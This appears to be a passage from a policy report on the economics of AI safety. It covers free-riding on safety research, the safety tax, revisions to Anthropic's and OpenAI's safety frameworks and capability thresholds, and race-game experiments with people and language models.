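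Shared testing bodies and research funds benefit every developer, so each would like the others to pay. Askell and colleagues list collaboration on shared research as one way to improve the prospects for cooperation. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes that governments top up developers' contributions using a formula called quadratic finance, which favours projects with many contributors. A project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions, so four equal contributions attract three times their total in public money. In the example above, a small additional contribution by one of the four would raise the project's budget by four times as much. The contributor would then get back 1.6 for each unit it put in, instead of 0.4, and so would gain by contributing.

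Restraint is the hardest contribution to safety to supply. A developer that delays a model bears the cost, while everyone shares in the lower risk, and its rivals may also take its customers. The economist Scott Barrett, whose classification AI Impacts uses, calls this kind of good "mutual restraint" and gives nuclear non-proliferation as an example. Agreements to exercise such restraint are hard to enforce. The temptation to free-ride on others' restraint reinforces the temptation to race, and both lead to the same outward behaviour.

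### The safety tax and the price of computing power

The safety tax is the additional cost of deploying an AI system that does what people intend, compared with an equally capable one that does not. In Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, the tax determines whether cheaper computing power makes AI safer. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance (X<sub>p</sub>) and safety (X<sub>s</sub>). Its performance p and safety s are

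p = B X<sub>p</sub><sup>β</sup> and s = A X<sub>s</sub><sup>α</sup> p<sup>−θ</sup>.

A and B measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work, while α and β measure how quickly the results grow with computing power. The exponent θ measures the safety tax, and the higher it is, the harder a more capable system is to make safe. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance, and s is the odds that it does not cause a disaster, so s = 9 means a 90% probability of safety.

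In the main version of the model, any developer can cause a disaster that hurts them all, so two developers that are each 90% safe have an 81% chance of avoiding one. Safety work by one developer therefore makes safety work by the other more worthwhile. If a developer goes from 80% to 90% safe, the overall risk falls by nine percentage points when its rival is 90% safe, but by only five when its rival is 50% safe.

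Cheaper computing power lets developers do more of both kinds of work. If a developer doubles both, its safety odds change by a factor of 2<sup>α − θβ</sup>. If α = β = 0.5 and the developer starts with a 90% probability of safety, doubling both raises that probability to 91% with a low tax of θ = 0.5, but lowers it to 86% with θ = 2. Jensen and colleagues find that the same threshold holds when identical developers respond to each other, so cheaper computing power lowers safety if θ is greater than α/β and raises it if θ is smaller. Nobody has measured θ for the most capable systems, so we can't use the model to determine whether today's falling costs raise or lower safety.

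In this model, a subsidy makes computing power cheaper for one developer. A modest subsidy can make everyone less safe if the tax is high, because the recipient puts too much of it into performance. A huge subsidy makes a safe outcome almost certain, because rivals can no longer compete and the recipient can concentrate on safety. This assumes the recipient wants performance only in order to win. If it also wants powerful AI sooner for its own sake, it may keep prioritising performance.

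Subsidising the more cautious developer can reduce safety. The subsidy usually helps if that developer thinks safety is much harder to achieve than its rival does, and if only the winner can cause a disaster. When their beliefs about this difficulty differ only slightly, the subsidy often lowers safety. If the developer is instead more cautious because it expects to lose more from a disaster, subsidising its rival is often better. The rival is quicker to cut corners when it falls behind, so easing the pressure on it improves safety more. Jensen and colleagues checked these claims numerically at many parameter values but did not prove them.

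None of these subsidies pays for safety alone, because recipients can use the same chips for safety or capability work. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying discounts for developers that commit to a level of safety. A regulator could also require a minimum amount of safety research, but it would have to distinguish that research from capability work, which is difficult.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) considers whether a single regulated developer should take the computing power for safety work from customers or from capability research. If customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, and the developer does more of the safety work early, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51% without any delay in capabilities. Taking the computing power from research would give safety work more time but delay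 better models. The analysis leaves out competitors, and in Gan's racing model competition offset part of the benefit of compulsory safety work.

### Who publishes and who pays

The best recent comparison of companies comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks. It counted publications up to 31 May 2026 on technical safety research relevant to extreme risks, leaving out model cards and papers on hallucinations.

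| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three companies produced 90% of these publications, which is roughly what one would expect if a few developers supply a public good and the rest use it. The total rose only from 40 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, although Anthropic's run-rate revenue grew ninefold during 2025. However, these counts give minor and major papers the same weight.

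Safety's share of all research is harder to establish. Strauss and colleagues classed 18% of the five companies' generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025 (383 of 2,157) as safety and reliability research, compared with 13% of the universities' papers. These figures cover a much broader range of work than the Future of Life Institute's count.

Finke (2026), in *How much of AI labs research is safety*, used a language model to classify blog posts and papers by title and found that safety's share was falling at Anthropic and rising at OpenAI. Anthropic's number of safety publications in the table nearly doubled in 2025, so its share could have fallen because it began publicising more of its other work. Commenters also pointed out that Finke's count had missed many posts on Anthropic's separate alignment blog. A more basic problem is that companies rarely publish the research that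 makes their best models more capable, so nobody can calculate safety's share of their total research from publications alone.

Funding figures are also patchy. In February 2026 OpenAI committed $7.5 million, about 80 minutes of revenue at its November run rate, to the Alignment Project, a fund for independent research created by the UK's AI Security Institute. The nonprofit foundation that controls OpenAI has promised at least $1 billion in the year from March 2026, with AI resilience as a core focus. Anthropic pays and mentors outside researchers through a fellowship programme. The Future of Life Institute found no dedicated grants for outside safety research at Meta, xAI, Mistral or the three Chinese companies it assessed. But Mistral and the Chinese companies release model weights, which lets outsiders do research they can't do on closed models.

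Figures on safety staff are even scarcer. The Future of Life Institute asked companies how many technical employees work mainly on safety research. Five companies answered its survey, but only Z.ai gave a number, "10+", for a team that works on immediate product safety. Olson (2026) roughly estimated in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight.

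There are promises and proposals for computing power, but no comparable data. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to use 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to align superintelligence, over four years. In 2024 Bengio and other researchers called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The 5% in Gan's models is an assumption. Gan also quotes Anthropic's description of its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" for research, model development, customers and internal use. That description doesn't list safety separately.

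### Why a low share is not proof of free-riding

A company that publishes no safety research may be free-riding, or it may not believe in the risk. According to the Future of Life Institute, Mistral's leaders consistently play down the dangers of frontier AI and sometimes dismiss them. If they are sincere, they would presumably spend little on safety even if nobody else worked on it, so they would not be free-riding, though their critics would consider them careless. Other companies may do safety work that they don't publish. Z.ai has no papers in the count but told the institute that it has an internal plan for keeping advanced AI controllable.

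A large output of safety research doesn't rule out free-riding either. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI can all use one another's findings, and each might do more safety work if the other two stopped. Measuring free-riding requires knowing how a company's effort changes when others change theirs, which none of these counts measures.

The public-goods argument may also exaggerate the problem, because publishing brings private rewards. Researchers often want credit for their work, so a company that lets them publish can hire better people. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also provide mentors for MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, which lets them get to know possible recruits. Strauss and colleagues found that each of these companies had far more citations for its safety and reliability research than any of the six universities. The Future of Life Institute treats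 publication as a signal of commitment to safety. In the example with four developers, a funder that receives 0.4 from the research gains overall only if talent, reputation and other private benefits are worth more than 0.6. Good practice may also spread if competitors copy it.

This reply explains why companies publish so much safety research that their rivals can use for free. It is less convincing for work that earns no admiration, such as repeating another team's tests, securing model weights or reporting faults in the company's own product. As Strauss and colleagues point out, the companies best placed to study the harms of AI in use have financial and reputational reasons to play them down. Companies concerned with their reputation therefore have more reason to pursue discoveries that make them look good, which may not be the ones that reduce risk most.

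## Defection, revision and conditional promises

A developer can race or free-ride without having promised anything, but it can defect only if there is a restraint to break, which may be a signed agreement, a published policy or a custom. Other people must also be acting on the expectation that the restraint will hold, and the developer must depart from it and gain because the others have not departed too.

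Game theorists often call the selfish choice in a prisoner's dilemma "defecting" even if the players never agreed on anything. In that sense, every developer that rushes is a defector. The narrower sense, breaking a promise, is more useful for judging companies, because a broken promise does additional damage by making later promises harder to believe, even from companies that have kept their word.

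### Hard cases

Suppose a company promises to stop at a certain level of capability, then announces a year before reaching it that it won't stop. This is better called a revision than a defection, because rivals have time to respond and the company gains little from their continued restraint. An open withdrawal comes closer to defection the shorter the notice is and the more others have already given up that they can't get back. For example, a rival may have delayed a model, or a legislature may have dropped a bill, because the company seemed to be restraining itself.

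A missed deadline is usually too minor to count as defection. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its compliance with its safety framework and found that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month interval ended. Nobody had relied on those three days, and Anthropic said the delay improved the tests. It also found that some evaluations had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, which is more serious because a model can then look less capable than it is. Anthropic lengthened the interval to six months. If a company extends a deadline every time it misses one, it could eventually undo its commitment without any single step looking like defection.

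Redefining a requirement is harder to judge, because the company can say that it has kept its word. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, such as employees able to steal a model, and put its ASL-3 safeguards into effect the same month. In the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company explains that too few employees could steal a model to significantly affect the risk, and that the main danger was large numbers of users getting around its safeguards. That may well be right, but when a company relaxes a standard shortly before having to meet it, outsiders can't tell whether it changed its mind about the danger or found the standard too hard to meet.

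A developer that uses an escape clause is not defecting if the clause was public and its conditions are met, since others relied on a promise that included the clause. If the developer alone decides whether the conditions are met, it may be able to abandon the promise whenever it likes, in which case others had little to rely on from the start.

A company that has promised nothing can defect only by breaking an established custom. It may still behave worse than a company that makes a demanding promise and keeps most of it. Critics who count only broken promises therefore give companies a reason to promise nothing.

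### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a good test of the definition because it began with a conditional promise to pause development. The first version, from September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which set out levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

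That version already allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions substantially, but only in an extreme emergency. A clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, would have to be scaling up so recklessly that it was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe, and AI would have to be useful in stopping it. Anthropic would act in consultation with governments and make its case in public as far as possible.

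Version 2.0, of October 2024, kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards but broadened the exception. Anthropic could now lower its requirements if another frontier developer had passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own addition to the risk would then be small. In return, it would acknowledge the overall danger from AI systems, including its own, and press the US government to regulate. An ordinary competitor could trigger this clause, and Anthropic no longer had to consult governments first. The pause had become a conditional commitment, a promise of safety effort that binds only if competitors act in a specified way.

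Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, replaced the old structure. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models were available. Second, governments had moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. Third, a single company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards for more capable models. Anthropic cited a finding by the research organisation RAND that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible".

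Anthropic calls the underlying difficulty a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but seemed likely enough to prepare for. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations on its own.

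With this rewrite, Anthropic revised a promise, but the change does not meet the full definition of defection. Anthropic did depart from a restraint, and others had relied on it to some extent, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version. But Anthropic's rivals were not holding to an unconditional pause that it could exploit, and it announced the change before reaching the levels at which the old promise would have been most burdensome. Employees who joined because of that promise, or outsiders who defended the company because of it, may still have a fair complaint about trust.

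### What the new conditions require

Anthropic's remaining promises about competitors are in Appendix A of its policy. The promises that can force a delay concern "highly capable" models, those that cross the policy's threshold for automating AI research. A company reaches this threshold if its models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of progress doubles and AI is plausibly responsible for much of the increase.

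| Scenario | Condition | Duty | Delay required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or soon to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, as far as it can tell | Yes, as needed, until it does so |
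| General upleveling | It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match or exceed it | Not necessarily |

None of these duties to delay applies in a close race with at least one careless competitor, because Anthropic then has no clear lead and its competitors do not all have strong safety measures. The models of racing predict the most danger in this case. The condition that every competitor have strong safety measures is also hard to meet. If there are four relevant competitors and each has an independent 80% chance of being able to show that it is careful, the chance that all four can is only 41%.

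Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause in any circumstances it thinks appropriate. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026. Because such pauses are voluntary, rivals can't rely on them in advance.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still current when the company updated its policy page on 2 December. Another revision may follow. According to *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic told investors in November that it was considering changes to keep frontier model development under human control.

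### The reward for not declaring a threshold crossed

Harsher consequences for crossing a threshold can make a company less likely to admit that it has crossed it. Suppose a company loses D from the delay if it declares a threshold crossed, and loses C if it stays silent and outsiders find out, which happens with probability r. If the company cares only about these losses, it stays silent whenever rC is less than D. A stricter pause raises D. An ambiguous threshold lowers r, because the company can defend its silence as a reasonable judgement.

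Anthropic's threshold for automated research leaves much room for judgement. In February 2026 the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the version then in force, though it admitted that this was increasingly difficult to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the policy. In April it clarified that the new threshold referred to a doubling in the pace of AI progress, which is harder to reach than a doubling in researchers' productivity. In July it added that steady or slowing progress would not cross the threshold, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI.

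The July change took effect one week before the date covered by Anthropic's next risk report. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company estimated in that report that the acceleration was less than a factor of two. The nonprofit evaluator METR, which saw a private version of the report, calculated that Anthropic's figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

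On 9 November Anthropic published a system card concluding, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The next day it told investors that the company had met the threshold after all, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The two statements are compatible, because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the direction of the company's research. But outsiders can't properly check the second, since Anthropic has not published the forecasts behind it.

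This history doesn't show that Anthropic manipulated the threshold. It gave a reason for each change, and it could have waited for firmer evidence before making the November declaration. In May 2025, under the old policy, it also activated stricter safeguards without being certain that a model required them. Still, a declaration under version 3.4 is much less burdensome than a pause would be. It brings external review, along with security and monitoring projects that the company had planned for this stage. Anthropic may now be more willing to admit that it has crossed a threshold because doing so has smaller consequences.

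OpenAI's disclosures about its Astra model are some evidence against the cynical view that developers will stay silent about dangerous capabilities. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that it did. No OpenAI model had received that designation before, and it required stronger safeguards. Developers do have an incentive to stay silent about such results, but customers who want a model for defending their own systems may find the announcement attractive.

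### Was Anthropic right to change its policy?

Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite of the policy, defended the changes in a personal post on the day they appeared. Karnofsky pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned from the start that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Still, it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic had committed to pausing even if no one else did, and Karnofsky held the company responsible for that impression. Karnofsky also argued that some of the old requirements were distorting safety work.

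The argument about distortion is good. If a company must meet a detailed requirement before it can release a model, its best safety staff may spend their time proving compliance when they could be working on a greater danger. Anthropic had another honest reason for changing the policy early. It could have kept the promise in name by defining the later safety levels to be easy to meet, but it says it rejected this because it would have undermined the policy's purpose.

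A promise to bear a cost is most valuable when keeping it becomes expensive. If a company revises the promise at that point, even openly and for good reasons, people will expect it to do the same with its current promises. Appendix A can influence rivals only if they believe that Anthropic would delay a profitable model, but the Board can change the appendix after consulting the company's trust.

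Anthropic also intended the old policy to start a race to the top, in which competitors adopt a developer's better safety practices. The company credits the policy with encouraging similar frameworks elsewhere and helping to shape laws in California, New York and the European Union that require developers to publish such frameworks. The new policy may weaken this influence, because any rivals that copied the strict commitments could also follow Anthropic in loosening them.

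GovAI's assessment of version 3.0 was mixed, which seems right. Anthropic gave up a restraint that might have stopped it. In exchange, it promised regular risk reports, external review in some circumstances, and a public roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as targets and not hard commitments. These measures make it easier to see what the company is doing, but they don't oblige it to stop if that is alarming. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a frequent critic of the company, credits it with making substantial sacrifices to take bold stands, but thinks a company can be the best of the available alternatives and still fall short of what the situation requires.

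### OpenAI's clause and its relatives

In April 2025, OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework to say that it may adjust its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has changed. It must also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

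OpenAI was still using the framework at the beginning of September 2026, when it applied it to Astra and linked to the April 2025 announcement. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, had reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework and that its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing power it needed. That increase makes it more tempting to invoke the competitor clause, since a rival without such monitoring could use the same computing power for research or customers.

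In 2025 Google DeepMind similarly described some of the safeguards in its Frontier Safety Framework as recommendations for the whole industry, and said that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Meta's framework of February 2025 instead reserved its highest risk category for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. A Meta model would therefore no longer meet that threshold once a rival had released an equally dangerous one.

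OpenAI's last condition prevents an unlimited race to the bottom because it requires a developer to stay more careful than its laxest rival. But the developer can still lower its standard almost to that rival's level, and so can every other developer with such a clause. One careless company could then lower the standard for the whole industry, as in the weakest-link problem.

The condition about overall risk is weaker than it sounds, because a developer can most easily say that cutting its safeguards makes no meaningful difference when overall risk is already highest. Suppose five developers each have an independent chance of causing a disaster. If four of them each have a 10% chance and the fifth raises its own from 10% to 20%, the total risk rises by 6.6 percentage points. If the other four each have a 50% chance, the same change adds only 0.6 points.

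That reasoning is correct for a single company if its rivals will do the same thing whatever it does, but misleading if they respond to its behaviour or if they are all making the same calculation about one another. Anthropic's current policy has a partial check on this. If the company relies heavily on comparisons with the risk from other developers, its Board and trust must both explicitly approve the risk report, which must describe what the company has done to encourage regulation. The check is partial because both bodies belong to the company and no outsider has a veto.

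### Starting strict or starting low

OpenAI's clause starts with strict safeguards and lets the company relax them if a rival is lax. Anthropic's Appendix A starts with weaker ones and obliges the company to do more if its rivals do. If a developer could see exactly what a single rival was doing, and the rival's choice were already fixed, these two approaches would lead to the same result. The developer would be careful if the rival was careful and rush if the rival rushed.

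They differ when the evidence is poor. Let q be the probability that the rival is careful, and let v be the probability that the developer can find out. If it starts strict, it relaxes only when it sees that the rival is lax, so it is careful with probability 1 − v(1 − q). If it starts low, it becomes careful only when it sees that the rival is careful, which has probability vq. The difference is

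1 − v(1 − q) − vq = 1 − v,

which does not depend on q at all. If the developer can see what its rival is doing only 30% of the time and the rival is equally likely to be careful or lax, a strict start leads to care 85% of the time and a low start 15% of the time.

In this example, a developer that starts strict has a 35% chance of being careful while its rival rushes, and one that starts low has the same chance of rushing while its rival is careful. With the stag hunt payoffs given earlier, the two mistakes are equally bad for the developer, so starting strict is better for it if the rival is more likely than not to be careful. The public would usually prefer the strict start, because it shares the danger of a disaster but has little stake in which company wins.

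The difference is greater when both developers use the same approach. If both start with strict safeguards, neither sees the other being lax, so both stay strict. But if both start with weak safeguards, each waits for the other to strengthen them first, and both can stay there even if they can see each other perfectly. Anthropic's policy avoids the worst of this because the company also promises some safeguards unconditionally. For example, it has said it will keep its ASL-3 protections, or better ones, regardless of what others do.

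Unlike an unconditional pause, a conditional promise can also give a rival in a prisoner's dilemma a reason to be careful. Without such a promise, the rival rushes even if it is sure that the developer will be careful. If the developer instead commits to copying the rival's choice, the rival gets a payoff of 3 by being careful, since both are then careful, and 2 by rushing, since both then rush. For this to work, the rival must choose first, believe the promise, and expect the developer to see what it has chosen.

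### Why tit for tat needs good information

When developers compete again with every new model, they can make such a promise through their behaviour. A developer playing tit for tat is careful in the first round and then copies what its rival did in the previous round. It never rushes first, punishes a rival that does, and returns to being careful as soon as the rival does. The strategy became famous around 1980, when it won the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

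The weakness of tit for tat is that one mistake can set off repeated retaliation. Suppose two developers both play tit for tat, and one wrongly concludes that the other has cut its safety testing, so it rushes its next model. The other then rushes the model after that, and the two take turns punishing each other until another mistake interrupts the pattern. If each misreads the other 5% of the time, the chance that a given developer is being careful falls to 67% after ten rounds and eventually approaches 50%. A lower error rate slows the decline but doesn't change the long-run figure. With the payoffs in the earlier table, each developer's average payoff falls from 3 to 2.5.

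Developers could reduce this damage by sometimes forgiving an apparent lapse. With the same payoffs, and if both care as much about later rounds as about the current one, a developer can forgive up to half of its rival's lapses before the rival gains by always rushing. But an undetected lapse has the same effect as a forgiven one, so if a developer notices fewer than half of its rival's lapses, tit for tat can't deter the rival from always rushing, even if the developer punishes every lapse it sees.

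AI companies may well be below that level of detection. A rival can see when a model comes out and how capable it is, but it can't easily see how much testing the company skipped or how well it monitors the models it uses internally. It may learn about a cut only several releases later, after the other company has gained from it. Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to tell whether one of its scenarios applies. Its promise to match careful competitors therefore depends on those competitors disclosing their safety practices, and a careful competitor that keeps them secret gets nothing in return.

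## What people and language models do when they play the race

In most of the models described so far, developers calculate their best responses. Real decision-makers also copy whoever seems to be doing well, react to a rival's last move and make mistakes. Researchers have studied the effects of such behaviour by modelling imitation and by having people and language models play a simplified AI race.

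### Strategies that spread by imitation

Evolutionary game theory studies which strategies become common when players imitate those who do better, without needing to calculate an equilibrium. From time to time, a player compares its payoff with another player's and may copy that player's strategy. Copying is more likely the further ahead the other player is. Players also occasionally try a strategy at random.

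*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) applies this approach to an AI race. An unsafe player moves s times as fast as a safe one and avoids the cost of precautions, but loses everything with probability p. Players can always be safe, always be unsafe, or be conditionally safe by playing tit for tat.

If the final prize is close and much larger than any income along the way, the result is easy to derive. Count the prize per round of work, so that two safe players get ½ each. Two unsafe players finish s times sooner and keep their winnings with probability 1 − p, so each gets s(1 − p)/2. An unsafe player facing a safe one always wins and gets s(1 − p), while the safe player gets nothing. Players therefore do better if all are safe than if all are unsafe when

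p > 1 − 1/s.

Imitation is harder to satisfy. It favours safety only if a safe player does better than an unsafe one when half of their opponents are of each type. This requires ½ > s(1 − p) + s(1 − p)/2, or

p > 1 − 1/(3s).

If unsafe players are 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Players face a dilemma between these thresholds, because everyone would gain if all were safe but unsafe behaviour spreads anyway. With five teams the upper threshold rises to 94%, because one unsafe team is enough to take the prize and a larger group is more likely to contain one. Tit for tat doesn't help in a short race, because a player that starts out safe and then copies its rival falls behind in the first round and never catches up.

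When the prize is far away, players depend more on their regular income, and careful strategies usually take over. Han and colleagues also find cases in which more risk-taking would be better for the players. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) similarly warns that punishing all unsafe behaviour can suppress useful innovation. However, these models measure welfare by the players' own payoffs, so a race that is beneficial by this measure could still be bad for the public. They also mostly assume that the winner takes everything, but *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that this need not be true of AI.

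### An experiment with people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online to play a version of this race in pairs. Each participant ran a company and chose between Safe development, which moved it forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. After each round, both players saw what the other had done and how far each had got. A race could first end after round five, and had a 20% chance of ending then and after each later round, which gives an average of nine rounds.

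A round paid each player 1 unit if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, or the two split the prize if they tied. Only the winner, or both players in a tie, then risked a setback that wiped out all their earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was the player's share of Unsafe moves multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner who had played Unsafe half the time under the 60% maximum had a 30% chance of losing everything.

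The expected payoffs for players who never change their minds show what kind of game this is.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Always Unsafe against always Safe | Always Safe against always Unsafe | Both always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

At 10% there is no dilemma, because two Unsafe players do slightly better than two Safe ones. At 60% and 90% the game is a stag hunt if players can choose only between these two strategies. Safe is then the better choice at 60% if a player is at least 68% sure that the rival will also be Safe, and at 90% if the player is at least 3% sure.

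From the second round on, participants played Unsafe 56% of the time at both the 60% and 90% levels. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered the prediction that people would be much more careful at 90%, meaning that they put it on public record before collecting the data. Participants also chose among six gambles, from a certain 28 units to a coin toss between 2 and 70, and their choice did not predict how they played the race. The researchers had used the gambles to measure people's general attitude to risk, which they had predicted would matter.

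People did play Unsafe more often when the risk was 10%, in 64% of their moves. The researchers added this group after the first participants had not behaved as expected and a revised model had suggested that lower risk would make a clearer difference. A simple comparison supports that prediction, but the groups differed in other ways. For example, South Africans made up 69% of the analysed participants at 10% and only 23% at 60%. The difference is no longer statistically significant in a regression that adjusts for nationality and other characteristics and allows for the two players in a pair influencing each other.

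### Rivals' moves and falling behind

After their main predictions were refuted, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 participants. The clearest was that people tended to play Unsafe after their rival had done so. In the fullest regression, the coefficient for a rival's Unsafe move was 0.607 (p = 0.002) for a player who had just played Safe and whose position was average. The odds of such a player choosing Unsafe were therefore about 1.8 times as high after an Unsafe move by the rival as after a Safe one, and the standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.3 to 2.7 for this ratio. If the player had a 50% chance of playing Unsafe after a Safe move by the rival, the chance after an Unsafe move would be about 65%.

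The finding in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, has weaker support. After both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was behind was associated with 34% higher odds of playing Unsafe (coefficient −0.296 per step ahead, p = 0.048). This result is no longer significant if the regression leaves out the player's first-round move (p = 0.113). After playing Unsafe themselves, players who were further ahead were, if anything, more likely to play Unsafe again.

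These analyses are exploratory, meaning the researchers chose them after seeing some of the results. Testing enough relationships will turn up a few that look significant by chance, so an exploratory finding needs a new experiment to confirm it. A result with a p-value of 0.048 could easily be one of these chance findings. The result for rivals' moves is more believable because it is stronger, appears in several versions of the regression, and resembles the reciprocity that people show in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. But its odds ratio falls to 1.3 and narrowly misses significance (p = 0.057) in the type of regression the researchers had preregistered, which allows some pairs to be more Unsafe than others throughout.

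Neither result establishes cause and effect, because a player's position and the rival's last move both depend on what happened earlier in the race, including the player's own choices.

### Four strategies for the same race

To explain these patterns, Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model with four strategies. Always Safe and Always Unsafe never change. Conditionally Safe is tit for tat. Conditionally Antisocial Safe starts with Unsafe and then copies the rival's previous move. They included it because many participants had started with Unsafe. The table compares the winning strategies when imitation strongly favours higher payoffs with what people did.

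| Maximum risk | Winning strategy | Unsafe moves in the model | Unsafe moves by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Always Unsafe | 99% | 64% |
| 60% | Conditionally Antisocial Safe | 98% | 56% |
| 90% | Conditionally Safe | 2% | 56% |

Always Safe is not an equilibrium at any of these levels, because a rival can win by half a step by playing Unsafe once and Safe from then on. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, that rival has less than a 7% chance of a setback. If both players open with Unsafe and then copy each other, they never return to Safe, which is why the model predicts almost only Unsafe moves at 60%.

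At 90% risk, the result depends on the odd fact that losing the game's race can protect a player from a setback. A Conditionally Safe player facing an Unsafe one stays half a step behind for the whole race. It never wins the prize, but it also never risks a setback, and its income from the rounds averages 16.6 units. Playing Unsafe from the start would give it an expected 27.2 units at 60% risk but only 6.8 at 90%, so at the higher risk it does better by losing. Losing a real AI race would not protect a developer from a catastrophe caused by the winner.

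The model comes closer to people's behaviour if imitation is much less accurate. In the best-fitting version, a player copies the strategy of someone earning 50 units more only 62% of the time, compared with almost always in the version shown above. All four strategies then survive, and the predicted rates move towards the middle. This fit supports the theory only modestly, because it depends largely on noise and the researchers had designed the strategies with the same participants in mind.

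### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with each model playing against a copy of itself. They also trained a program to predict each player's next move and noted which facts about the race the program relied on most. In another experiment, they gave the models personas that described the company's executive at one of six levels, from very cautious to very willing to take risks.

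| Player | Unsafe moves in the first five rounds | Most useful predictor of the next move | Rise in Unsafe moves from most cautious to most risk-seeking persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 56% | Rival's last move | Not applicable |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Gap in progress | 51 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last move | 61 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Maximum risk | 82 points |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | None stands out | 98 points |
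| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | Maximum risk | 63 points |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 73–83% | Rival's last move | Not tested |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | Maximum risk | Not tested |

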